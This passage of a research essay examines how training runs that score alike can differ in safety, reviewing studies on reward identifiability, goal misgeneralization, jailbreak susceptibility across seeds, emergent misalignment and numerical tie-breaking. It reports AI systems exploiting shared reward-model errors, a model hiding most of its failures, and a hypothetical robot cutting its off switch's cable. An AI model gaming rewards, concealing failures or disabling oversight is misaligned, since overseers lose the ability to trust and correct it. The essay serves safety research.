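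In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove a similar result for agents whose objective also rewards some randomness in their actions. Demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant.

### Changes to a reward that preserve the best behavior

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue how far a reward function can change before different kinds of data reveal the change. One long-known change is potential shaping. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), with 0 for states that end the task, and adds

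γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each move. This never changes which policies are optimal, in any environment.

Potential-based reward shaping can't break a tie between optimal routes. Suppose the designers of the vase robot set the discount factor to 0.9 and try to keep the robot off the vase by giving the vase's square a potential of −100. Entering the square now adds −90 to the reward. Leaving it for the goal adds 100, which is worth 90 when discounted by one step. The two amounts cancel, and the routes tie as before.

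Skalse and colleagues then describe every change that preserves the optimal policies in a given environment. Choose any number Ψ(s) as the new value of each state. The new reward R′ must satisfy

E[R′ + γΨ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly the actions that were optimal before. The other actions must fall short, but by any amount. An expert who takes every optimal action some of the time reveals the reward up to changes of this kind and no further.

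Perfect demonstrations therefore show which actions are best but not by how much. An expert who loses 0.001 for breaking the vase behaves the same as one who loses 1,000. But with the smaller penalty, the two routes are nearly tied, so a robot that learned that reward and estimated values with some error would often break the vase. Skalse and colleagues point out that learning algorithms often miss the optimum, so it may be wise to infer how a reward ranks all policies, not only which ones are best.

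The expert's own tie-breaking also limits what an observer can learn. If the expert always goes down first, the observer can't tell whether the expert is avoiding the vase or just picking one of two equally good routes. Skalse and Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that demonstrations from an optimal expert generally don't reveal the full set of optimal policies unless the expert shows every optimal action.

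People's mistakes when comparing behavior can reveal how much the rewards differ. Suppose people compare two pieces of behavior and choose the better one with a probability that rises with the difference in reward. Under the usual formula, choosing it 73% of the time implies a difference of 1 unit, and 95% implies about 3. People who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the rewards. Knowing that one result is good, another fair and a third bad doesn't settle whether a guaranteed fair result is better than a coin toss between the good and the bad. Inferring the size of the differences from mistakes depends on unlimited data and on people making mistakes exactly as the formula assumes.

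### When the environment changes

Reward functions that lead to the same action in one building may lead to different actions in another. Suppose a robot carrying a bowl of soup can take an elevator, which is worth 1 for certain, or a ramp, where it might spill the soup. One reward function gives 4 for a clean arrival by the ramp and 0 for a spill. Another mistakenly gives 0 for a clean arrival and 4 for a spill.

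| Chance of a clean arrival by ramp | Ramp's value, correct reward | Ramp's value, reversed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (training building) | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 3.6 |

In the training building, the ramp is worth 2 and is the best choice under both reward functions, so we can't tell the functions apart from demonstrations there. Under the reversed reward, the robot takes the elevator in a building with a better ramp, but takes the ramp in a building with a worse one and spills the soup.

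Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average for each action the same. They prove that it can give an action any average reward in the new environment wherever the action's chances of leading to each next state have changed, so the learned reward is no guide to what the robot should do there. The result covers demonstrations by optimal experts and by the two standard kinds of imperfect expert. Asking people to compare a clean arrival with a spill would expose the reversed reward, but comparisons limited to what can happen in training don't determine the reward for anything else.

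Skalse and Abate show that if the transition probabilities of a new environment differ from the old one's in even one state, rewards that fit the old data can be as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided that actions affect what happens next.

This is a worst case, and it can require extreme rewards. Suppose the chance of a clean arrival rises only from 50% to 51%. A reward of −49 for a clean arrival and 53 for a spill still makes the ramp worth 2 in the training building but only 0.98 in the new one, so the robot switches to the elevator. A designer who knew no reward should be larger than 10 could rule this function out. The theorem also assumes that rewards can depend on which state an action happens to lead to, as they do in the soup example.

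Designers who can't collect more data need a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the data they have. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose using the "average" policy over a bounded set of these rewards, and show that planning with the set's average reward produces it. The average policy seems a reasonable guess about what the expert would do, but it isn't a safety criterion. If as many of these rewards favored breaking vases as opposed it, their average could again give no weight to whether a vase breaks.

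### Twenty-five reward models with nearly equal accuracy

Most language-model developers infer rewards from human preferences rather than demonstrations. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the answer they preferred a higher score. As with the comparisons of behavior above, the predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the prediction.

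An arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores is harmless when a single model chooses between answers to the same prompt, but it matters when developers combine several models. If each model has its own constant and the developers use the lowest score, the model with the lowest constant may decide every case. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the scores of the two answers in each pair toward a sum of zero.

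Their main experiment showed that reward models can also differ in ways that matter more. They trained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch, each with a different random seed that set the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news without factual errors. They did this at three model sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters.

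At the largest size, average accuracy on familiar data was 71.4% for Reddit summaries, 69.2% for helpfulness and 91.3% for factual accuracy. The standard deviation across the 25 models was below one percentage point on all three tasks, so the models were tied in training for most practical purposes.

The researchers then used the reward models for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. This table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same answer out of 16. Two models choosing at random would agree about 6% of the time.

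| Task | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 57% | 40% |
| Helpfulness | 55% | 44% |

The scores diverged as well. For Reddit summaries, picking the best of 64 answers instead of taking a single one raised the average score by 2.21, as measured by the reward model used to pick. The gain was 1.96 when measured by reward models that shared its pretraining seed and 1.68 when measured by those with other pretraining seeds, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement did not carry over to the latter. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to maximize one reward model's score, the reward models' scores for its answers diverged further as training went on, especially between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

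### What ensembles fixed

If reward models make different mistakes, combining them should help. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and combined their scores using the mean, the median, the lowest score, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The choice of method made little difference, and the mean was usually at or near the top. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected answer higher than an ordinary answer from the original language model.

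| Selection by | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| A single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining seed | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the errors. A separate language model that wasn't trained on those data also favored the ensembles.

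Ensembles helped more when optimization was strong. In reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the language model close to its original behavior. With the smallest reward models on the helpfulness task, cutting the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.025 reduced the larger model's score from 1.43 to −0.35 when a single reward model guided training. With the mean of five models from different pretraining seeds, the score fell only from 1.51 to 1.22.

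But the ensembles did not prevent failures that all their members shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were lists. Its Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages. When it was trained for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided numerical errors. The reward models had all generalized beyond the training data in the same way, so averaging their scores did not correct these failures.

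### Why agreement between judges proves little

The reward models of 2023 were tiny by current standards, but shared errors are still a problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain it mathematically. Suppose J judges, which may be reward models or language models asked to grade answers, each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their mean score is

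σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.6σ². An unlimited number of judges would reduce it only to 0.5σ². Five such judges reduce the variance as much as about 1.7 independent judges would, and nine as much as 1.8. Afrin and Shihab cite another 2026 paper, Guneet Kohli's "Nine judges, two effective votes".

Disagreement between judges measures only the errors that they don't share. If every judge scores lists one point too high, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so developers need evidence from outside the ensemble. According to their review, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that the uncertainty estimated from an ensemble of reward models was only weakly related to the ensemble's error.

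Searching over more candidate answers makes the judges' shared errors more harmful, because the search tends to find answers they overrate. Under the paper's assumptions, the search term in the bound on this overrating grows in proportion to the square root of log K, where K is the number of candidates, so going from 4 candidates to 64 multiplies that term by about 1.7.

In an experiment with five judges, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing answers by the mean of the judges' scores gave a correct answer for 10% of them, so the ensemble usually missed an available correct answer. Five judges did better than one by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was clearly better than the mean. Since the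 language model rarely solved a problem, these results may not carry over to stronger models.

A judge's overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well it chooses between answers. Afrin and Shihab describe a 2026 study by Eddie Landesberg of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The judge's overall agreement with the correct labels greatly overstated how well it picked the best of four answers to the same prompt, because much of that agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't affect the choice.

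Outside evidence is easiest to get where a program can check the answer. On the math problems, the scores of two further judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so developers checking an ensemble could reach different conclusions depending on which judge they used. Afrin and Shihab also tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the ensemble's error for the math problems, using the known answers and one outside judge. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would require about 100,000 pairs.

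## Safety differences between training runs that score alike

Developers usually judge a new model by its score on test examples that resemble its training data. Two training runs can produce models that score almost the same but differ in safety, much as the 25 reward models with nearly equal accuracy often preferred different answers. Researchers look for such differences by repeating a training run with a new random seed and comparing the models' behavior.

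### Underspecification and the seed test

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training examples but aren't used in training. One of these models may have learned exactly what its designers wanted, but a procedure that uses only the held-out score has no basis for selecting it over the others and may return a different one. The existence of a good model among the top scorers therefore supports only a weak safety claim.

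Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D. If that rate is 0.3 a day, then β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both fit the early data perfectly. The forecast peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once under the first pair, and about 40% under the second. The forecast a researcher gets can depend on the value of D at which the software starts its search.

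If a training procedure is underspecified, identically trained models may have different faults. In a more familiar failure, relying on the wrong feature improves the score, so we would expect every training run to produce a model with the same fault. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, so a model that looks for ink can score better than one that ignores it.

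D'Amour and colleagues test for this by training a model several times, changing only the random seed. They confirm that the resulting models score nearly the same on the ordinary test, then give each one a stress test, which measures behavior that the ordinary test doesn't cover. In one case they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos.

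| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Objects in varied settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The models' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary photos, and a model's accuracy on ordinary photos did little to predict its accuracy on distorted ones. On the last test the spread was small enough that luck might explain it, so the researchers calculated how much accuracy would vary if mistakes fell on the 50 models at random. The actual spread was larger than chance would plausibly produce (p = 0.002). On ordinary photos the spread was about what chance would produce (p = 0.20), so the 50 models were tied as far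 as that test could show.

The same kind of check weakened another result. Ten skin-condition classifiers seemed to differ in how accurate they were for patients with different skin types. Chance could explain the differences for one of the two skin types with the most notable variation (p = 0.29), but the differences for the other looked more systematic (p = 0.03).

### The agent that runs past the coin

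A seed test misses a training tie if every run breaks it the same way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes several agents for which this happened. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level, dodges obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score on every level, even though the reward was correctly specified. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

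In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested their trained agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. The difference is too large to be luck over so many levels, but it doesn't show that the agent was trying to get the coin. It may just have been better at surviving monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

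Langosco and colleagues found the same behavior across several training seeds, so the seed did not break this tie. More likely, something about the network or the training method made going right easier to learn. If D'Amour and colleagues had compared these agents with one another, they would have seen little variation and might have missed the problem. They call their method conservative because changing the seed explores only some of the models that training could return.

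Another experiment shows how strong such a bias can be. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Training had given it no reason to favor either color or shape, but it chose the gem 89% of the time.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal earns slightly less reward than the right one. In a different maze, the reward was a piece of cheese, always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, so that heading for the corner no longer always worked. The agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large. In CoinRun, however, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022),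 agents also learned to get the coin if its position varied enough during training.

### Which harmful requests 150 language models refuse

Developers pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Jailbreaks are prompts worded to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a second model trained in the same way on the same data would fail on the same jailbreaks.

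Chang and colleagues used 25 data recipes, each a different way of choosing, filtering and mixing the pretraining text. DataDecide, a public collection of models, has three models for each recipe, each with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), that differ only in their pretraining seed. The researchers gave each of these 75 models the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the training examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a separate model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

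For every pair of models, the researchers correlated how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. With only 20 answers per prompt, chance would keep even two identical models from matching perfectly. To correct for this noise, the researchers measured how repeatable each model's results were by comparing its odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. For example, if two models had a measured correlation of 0.935 and each model's results had a reliability of 0.95, the corrected correlation would be 0.935/0.95, or 0.984.

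| What two models have in common | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Same data recipe, different pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Different data recipe and pretraining run | 0.779 |

A new pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173. Changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes.

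With a correlation of 0.811, the models still had a lot in common, partly because nearly every model refuses the plainest harmful requests and gives in to the strongest jailbreaks. To remove this effect, the researchers took 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 300 requests with one of 91 jailbreak templates. They estimated how hard each request was to refuse and how strong each template was, then subtracted both. On these prompts, the gap in correlation between models from the same pretraining run and models from different runs of the same recipe rose from 0.210 to 0.525.

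These differences affect what a safety tester can conclude from one model. Of the 91 templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs with different post-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. Of the prompts that got past one model in at least 90% of attempts, 61% also reached that rate on a model from another run of the same recipe.

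Testers can still learn something about other runs from a single model. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run of the same recipe. But another run may have weaknesses that testing the first would not reveal. Each run's pattern of failures is so distinctive that Chang and colleagues could match every model to its pretraining run among the 75, even after post-training with a new seed. With just 50 randomly chosen prompts, they were still right 98% of the time.

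### How often the models failed

The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in overall failure rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed. The 95% intervals are wide, at 12% to 70% for the recipe and 16% to 59% for the run, so it isn't firmly established that the recipe mattered more than the run.

This distinction matters for training ties because two models can have the same failure rate but fail on different prompts. If each failed on 280 of 1,000 prompts, a benchmark that reports only the total would score them equally. Yet the fixes that resolved all 280 failures in one model might resolve far fewer in the other.

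Even the total failure rate is hard to estimate from one model. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the opposite order from the six-model averages 23% of the time. A single model's failure rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differed from one another. Using three pretraining runs reduced this error to 2.0 points.

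Chang and colleagues also checked whether the judge could have created the result. Two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote each answer or how the judge had labeled it. The correlation between models from the same run was higher than between models from different runs, by 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The judge overlooked many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 53%, which an audit lowered to 28%, so the comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the raw rates. The gap between same-run and different-run models was also nearly unchanged when the researchers repeated post-training on one recipe with different safety examples.

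### Training again from the same seed

Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and example order. If the seed determined which jailbreaks worked, the reruns should have behaved like the original.

Repeating a pretraining run with the same seed did not reproduce the same model. After post-training, models from different same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds of that recipe and 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. The two reruns used the same hardware and software as each other, but their correlation was only 0.851. Tiny differences in how the processors carried out the arithmetic were apparently enough to change the outcome of training.

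The researchers also trained models that shared only the initial weights or only the order of the examples with another run. Neither made the models detectably more alike. So even if a developer publishes the seed, data and code, others may still need the trained weights to reproduce the model's weaknesses.

### What fine-tuning seeds change

Most companies that adapt a model start from someone else's pretrained weights, so they control only the fine-tuning seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless question-and-answer datasets, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled.

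Fine-tuning made the models more harmful with every combination of model and data, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed, after four passes through the Dolly data set.

Some of that range could be luck, because the models picked their words partly at random. If a model had a 77.5% chance of fulfilling each request, independently of the other requests, its score would have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The highest and lowest scores of five identical models would then differ by about 5 points on average. The observed range was 9 points, but it was the largest among the cases the researchers looked at. To separate the effect of the training seed from that of random word choice, they tested one model repeatedly and tested all five with random word choice turned off. Scores still varied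 somewhat with it turned off, and only the seed could explain that. The 9-point range includes variation from random word choice too, so it probably overstates the seed's effect.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning seeds to trace the origin of 32 cognitive biases. One was the framing effect, in which a model might prefer a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for each combination.

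The biases changed somewhat from seed to seed, and a few went from nearly absent to strong. But models with the same pretraining generally resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 on a measure of how separate the groups were, where the maximum is 1, and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, but only the first was higher than the researchers would expect from shuffling the labels. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

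This result matches the refusal study's finding that pretraining is important, but it can't show which part of pretraining matters, because OLMo and T5 differ in their text, design and size as well as their random choices. Chang and colleagues could separate the effect of the run from the effect of the data because they had several runs of each recipe.

### Seeds and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a more alarming effect of fine-tuning, in which a model that learns a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models for it in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, with two seeds each. They fine-tuned every model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and another model scored the results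 from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences.

| Model | Parameters | One seed | Other seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
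| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. The seed also seemed to affect when the problem appeared. Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment up to step 24 of 40 with one seed, but only up to step 12 with the other.

The table doesn't quite show that three of these models are safe or unsafe depending on the seed. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, 1.34 is not significant and 2.29 is, but both could be noisy measurements of one true effect of about 1.8. The 720 completions per model make each score more precise, but we can't use them to predict how a third training run would turn out.

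*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment in models that learn to exploit flaws in their rewards, repeats its main comparisons with each training run counted once. With five runs in each of two groups, there are 252 ways to divide the ten runs, and the most extreme division gives a two-sided p-value of 2/252, or 0.008. With two runs in each group there are only six ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.33. By that standard, two runs per group are too few to establish a difference for any single model, however many questions it answers.

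Some evidence also suggests that the choice of run matters little here. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied how quickly training adjusted the weights. They looked for a run that fit the advice at least as well as another but gave clearly better answers elsewhere, and found none. Some runs seemed better at first, but the gaps shrank as the researchers asked more questions. This suggests that runs that learned the advice equally well were about equally misaligned, at least for this model and data. However, the researchers varied the learning schedule instead of the seed, and tested only one kind of advice.

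An overall score might also hide differences between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior in models fine-tuned on 13 data sets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently, just as two models with the same failure rate can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. The usual rates also depend on which questions researchers ask, which model judges the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned.

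### How well the comparison with ties holds up

Training runs rarely match as closely as routes A and B in the warehouse, which were worth exactly 10 each. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a language model with more than 20 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using three seeds. Its average scores on a Greek test were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The choice of test questions could change a score by about 3.4 points, so it probably doesn't fully explain the low result.

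All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, which was the behavior the researchers cared about. Here the seed affected the ordinary score but hardly changed the language of reasoning, the opposite of what happened with ResNet-50. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with this much variation, they would need about 11 seeds per training method to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2.

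Most of the safety studies above compared models trained the same way but did not select for equal test scores. They therefore show that repeating a training procedure can change a model's safety, but not quite that equally good models differ in safety. D'Amour and colleagues come closest to showing this, because they first checked that the models' ordinary test scores were level. Even in their study, "tied" means only that the test didn't detect a difference, which a longer test might have.

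Another worry is that small models vary more than the large ones people use. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike across seeds, while the smallest models' predictions ended up about as different as they had been at the start.

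The refusal study offers only limited reassurance that the problem shrinks as models grow. For the one recipe that Chang and colleagues tested at several sizes, the gap between shared and separate pretraining runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. The drop at a billion might be the start of a decline, but three sizes are too few to predict the gap in models hundreds of times larger. In the emergent misalignment results, the biggest difference between seeds was in DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two largest models.

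*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) shows how hard it is to measure small effects at this scale. Fine-tuning the model's response style raised its rate of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points with three different seeds. Only the first increase was clearly above zero after allowing for the choice of questions. The apparent twofold difference in size could be partly noise, so the study sensibly reports a range instead of treating one run's result as the effect.

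A safety test of the exact model that a company releases still addresses the selection claim directly, since the company has already picked its model. Differences between runs become a problem when the company retrains the model and relies on the old results, or when researchers call a training method safe because one run went well.

Suppose a method produces an unsafe model in some unknown share of runs, and a perfect test could identify every unsafe model. If three independent runs all passed, the share could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. To bring that upper limit below 5%, 59 runs would all have to pass. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of processor time, so 59 runs would take about 885,000 hours.

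## What settles ties in practice

A tie-breaking rule can be as simple as the order of a list or as complicated as the geometry of a neural network's weights.

### The order of the list

Programs usually choose the best action from a list of values with a function called argmax, which returns the position of the largest value. According to the documentation of NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, its argmax returns the first of several equal maxima. *torch.argmax* in PyTorch, a popular library for training neural networks, follows the same rule. If the warehouse robot's software lists its routes as A, B and C, with values of 10, 10 and 9, the robot takes A on every trip and leaves its off switch intact. If a programmer lists B first, the robot takes B and cuts the switch's cable on its first trip.

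Not all software guarantees this. TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, documents one version of argmax with no guaranteed result in a tie and another that returns the smallest index. With MindSpore, the result may not be the first maximum when the program runs on Ascend processors, so moving the software to a different chip could change the robot's route.

The documentation can also be wrong. In a forum thread titled *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a PyTorch 1.6 user reported that `argmax` returned the last position in a list of four zeros instead of the first. Another user recalled that version 1.7 had fixed this. For a robot choosing only between routes B and A, listed in that order, the fix would have changed its choice from A, the safe route, to B, the unsafe one.

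### Rounding and the order of addition

Rounding can create a tie or break one. Between 256 and 512, the bfloat16 number format can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which is halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for halfway cases rounds it down to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 comes to 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) comes to 258. Two routes with the same three rewards could get different totals if the processor added them in different orders.

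A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and under greedy decoding the software takes the one with the highest score. Processors compute these scores by splitting long sums into parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can depend on how many requests they are handling. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt can get one answer alone and another in a batch, because a different order can change the last digit of a score and so reverse the top two. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that this matters only where several tokens have similar scores. Such near ties are common in models that reason at length before answering, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

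Exact ties occur too. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model 100 math problems twice, once with bfloat16 arithmetic and once with FP16, a format that keeps more digits. The model's two outputs differed on 59 of the problems. In 30 of those, the top two tokens had exactly the same bfloat16 score at the point where the outputs first differed.

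A fixed tie-breaking rule didn't help. Du and colleagues rounded scores to multiples of 0.001 and chose the lower-numbered token when scores tied, but the two formats still agreed on only 41 problems. Each format calculates slightly different scores, so two tokens can tie in one format but not in the other. Recalculating the top candidates more precisely whenever their scores were within 0.001 of each other raised agreement to 63 problems.

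A larger model got 27 of 100 questions right in one format and 28 in the other, but it got 19 questions right in only one of the two. A company that compared only the totals would have concluded that switching formats changed almost nothing.

Rounding errors have affected safety research. In the first version of Holtman's car-factory simulator, they sometimes caused people to press the button one step late.

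### Training runs with every seed fixed

Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so a rounding difference can grow. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer image classifier, then repeated the run with one weight changed by the smallest amount the computer could store. After three passes through the data, one model was 41% accurate and the other 31%, though both reached about 90% by the end of training.

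The researchers then trained 100 models that differed only in which single weight they had changed. On average, a pair of these models gave different labels to 10.6% of the test images. When the researchers also varied the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, the figure was 10.7%. So any source of randomness that changes the weights seems to produce nearly as much disagreement between models as all the sources combined.

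Linear models, which have no hidden layers, were an exception. Changing one weight in the same way changed none of their predictions, because training leads such models to the same solution from nearby starting points. Adding just one hidden layer made training unstable.

This explains why fixing the seed often isn't enough. Same-seed reruns in the 2026 refusal study gave different results, and when Chang and colleagues did short test runs, the training losses of two runs with the same seed matched for only two steps. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) reviews results from Pham and colleagues, who found that hardware and software effects alone could change a model's overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and its accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%.

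Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) give the clearest safety example in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*. They trained a language model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The model had already learned to admit when its solution had failed. Training then rewarded only correct solutions, so it did not directly favor either admitting failure or not admitting it.

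The researchers fixed the seed and the data and changed only how the software divided each batch of examples for processing. With exact arithmetic, this would have made no difference. Across six ways of dividing the batch, the model solved between 33% and 46% of the puzzles and reported between 19% and 85% of its failures.

Repeating a run with the same division of batches gave identical results five times out of five. Developers who control the whole system can therefore make training repeatable, but this only keeps the tie-breaking rule constant. A developer who always divides batches the way that led to 19% will reliably get a model that hides most of its failures.

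A second experiment suggests that rounding has this much influence only over behavior that training doesn't specify. Feng and colleagues taught models to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when to say it. After further training, how often the models said it ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt told the model whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly to the end. The instability also isn't universal, since smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi didn't show such a large spread in how often the models admitted failure.

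### Rewarding randomness

Some training methods settle ties deliberately by rewarding an agent for keeping its choices varied. In entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes

E[Q(a)] + τH(π)

Here Q(a) is the value of action a, H(π) is the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), and the temperature τ sets how much weight entropy gets relative to value.

To find the best policy, imagine moving a sliver of probability from action b to action a. The agent gains Q(a) − Q(b) in value and loses τ(log π(a) − log π(b)) in entropy. At the optimum these are equal, so

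π(a)/π(b) = exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/τ)

Each action's probability is therefore proportional to exp(Q/τ). For the robot, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | Route A (safe) | Route B (unsafe) | Route C (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 10 | 34% | 34% | 31% |

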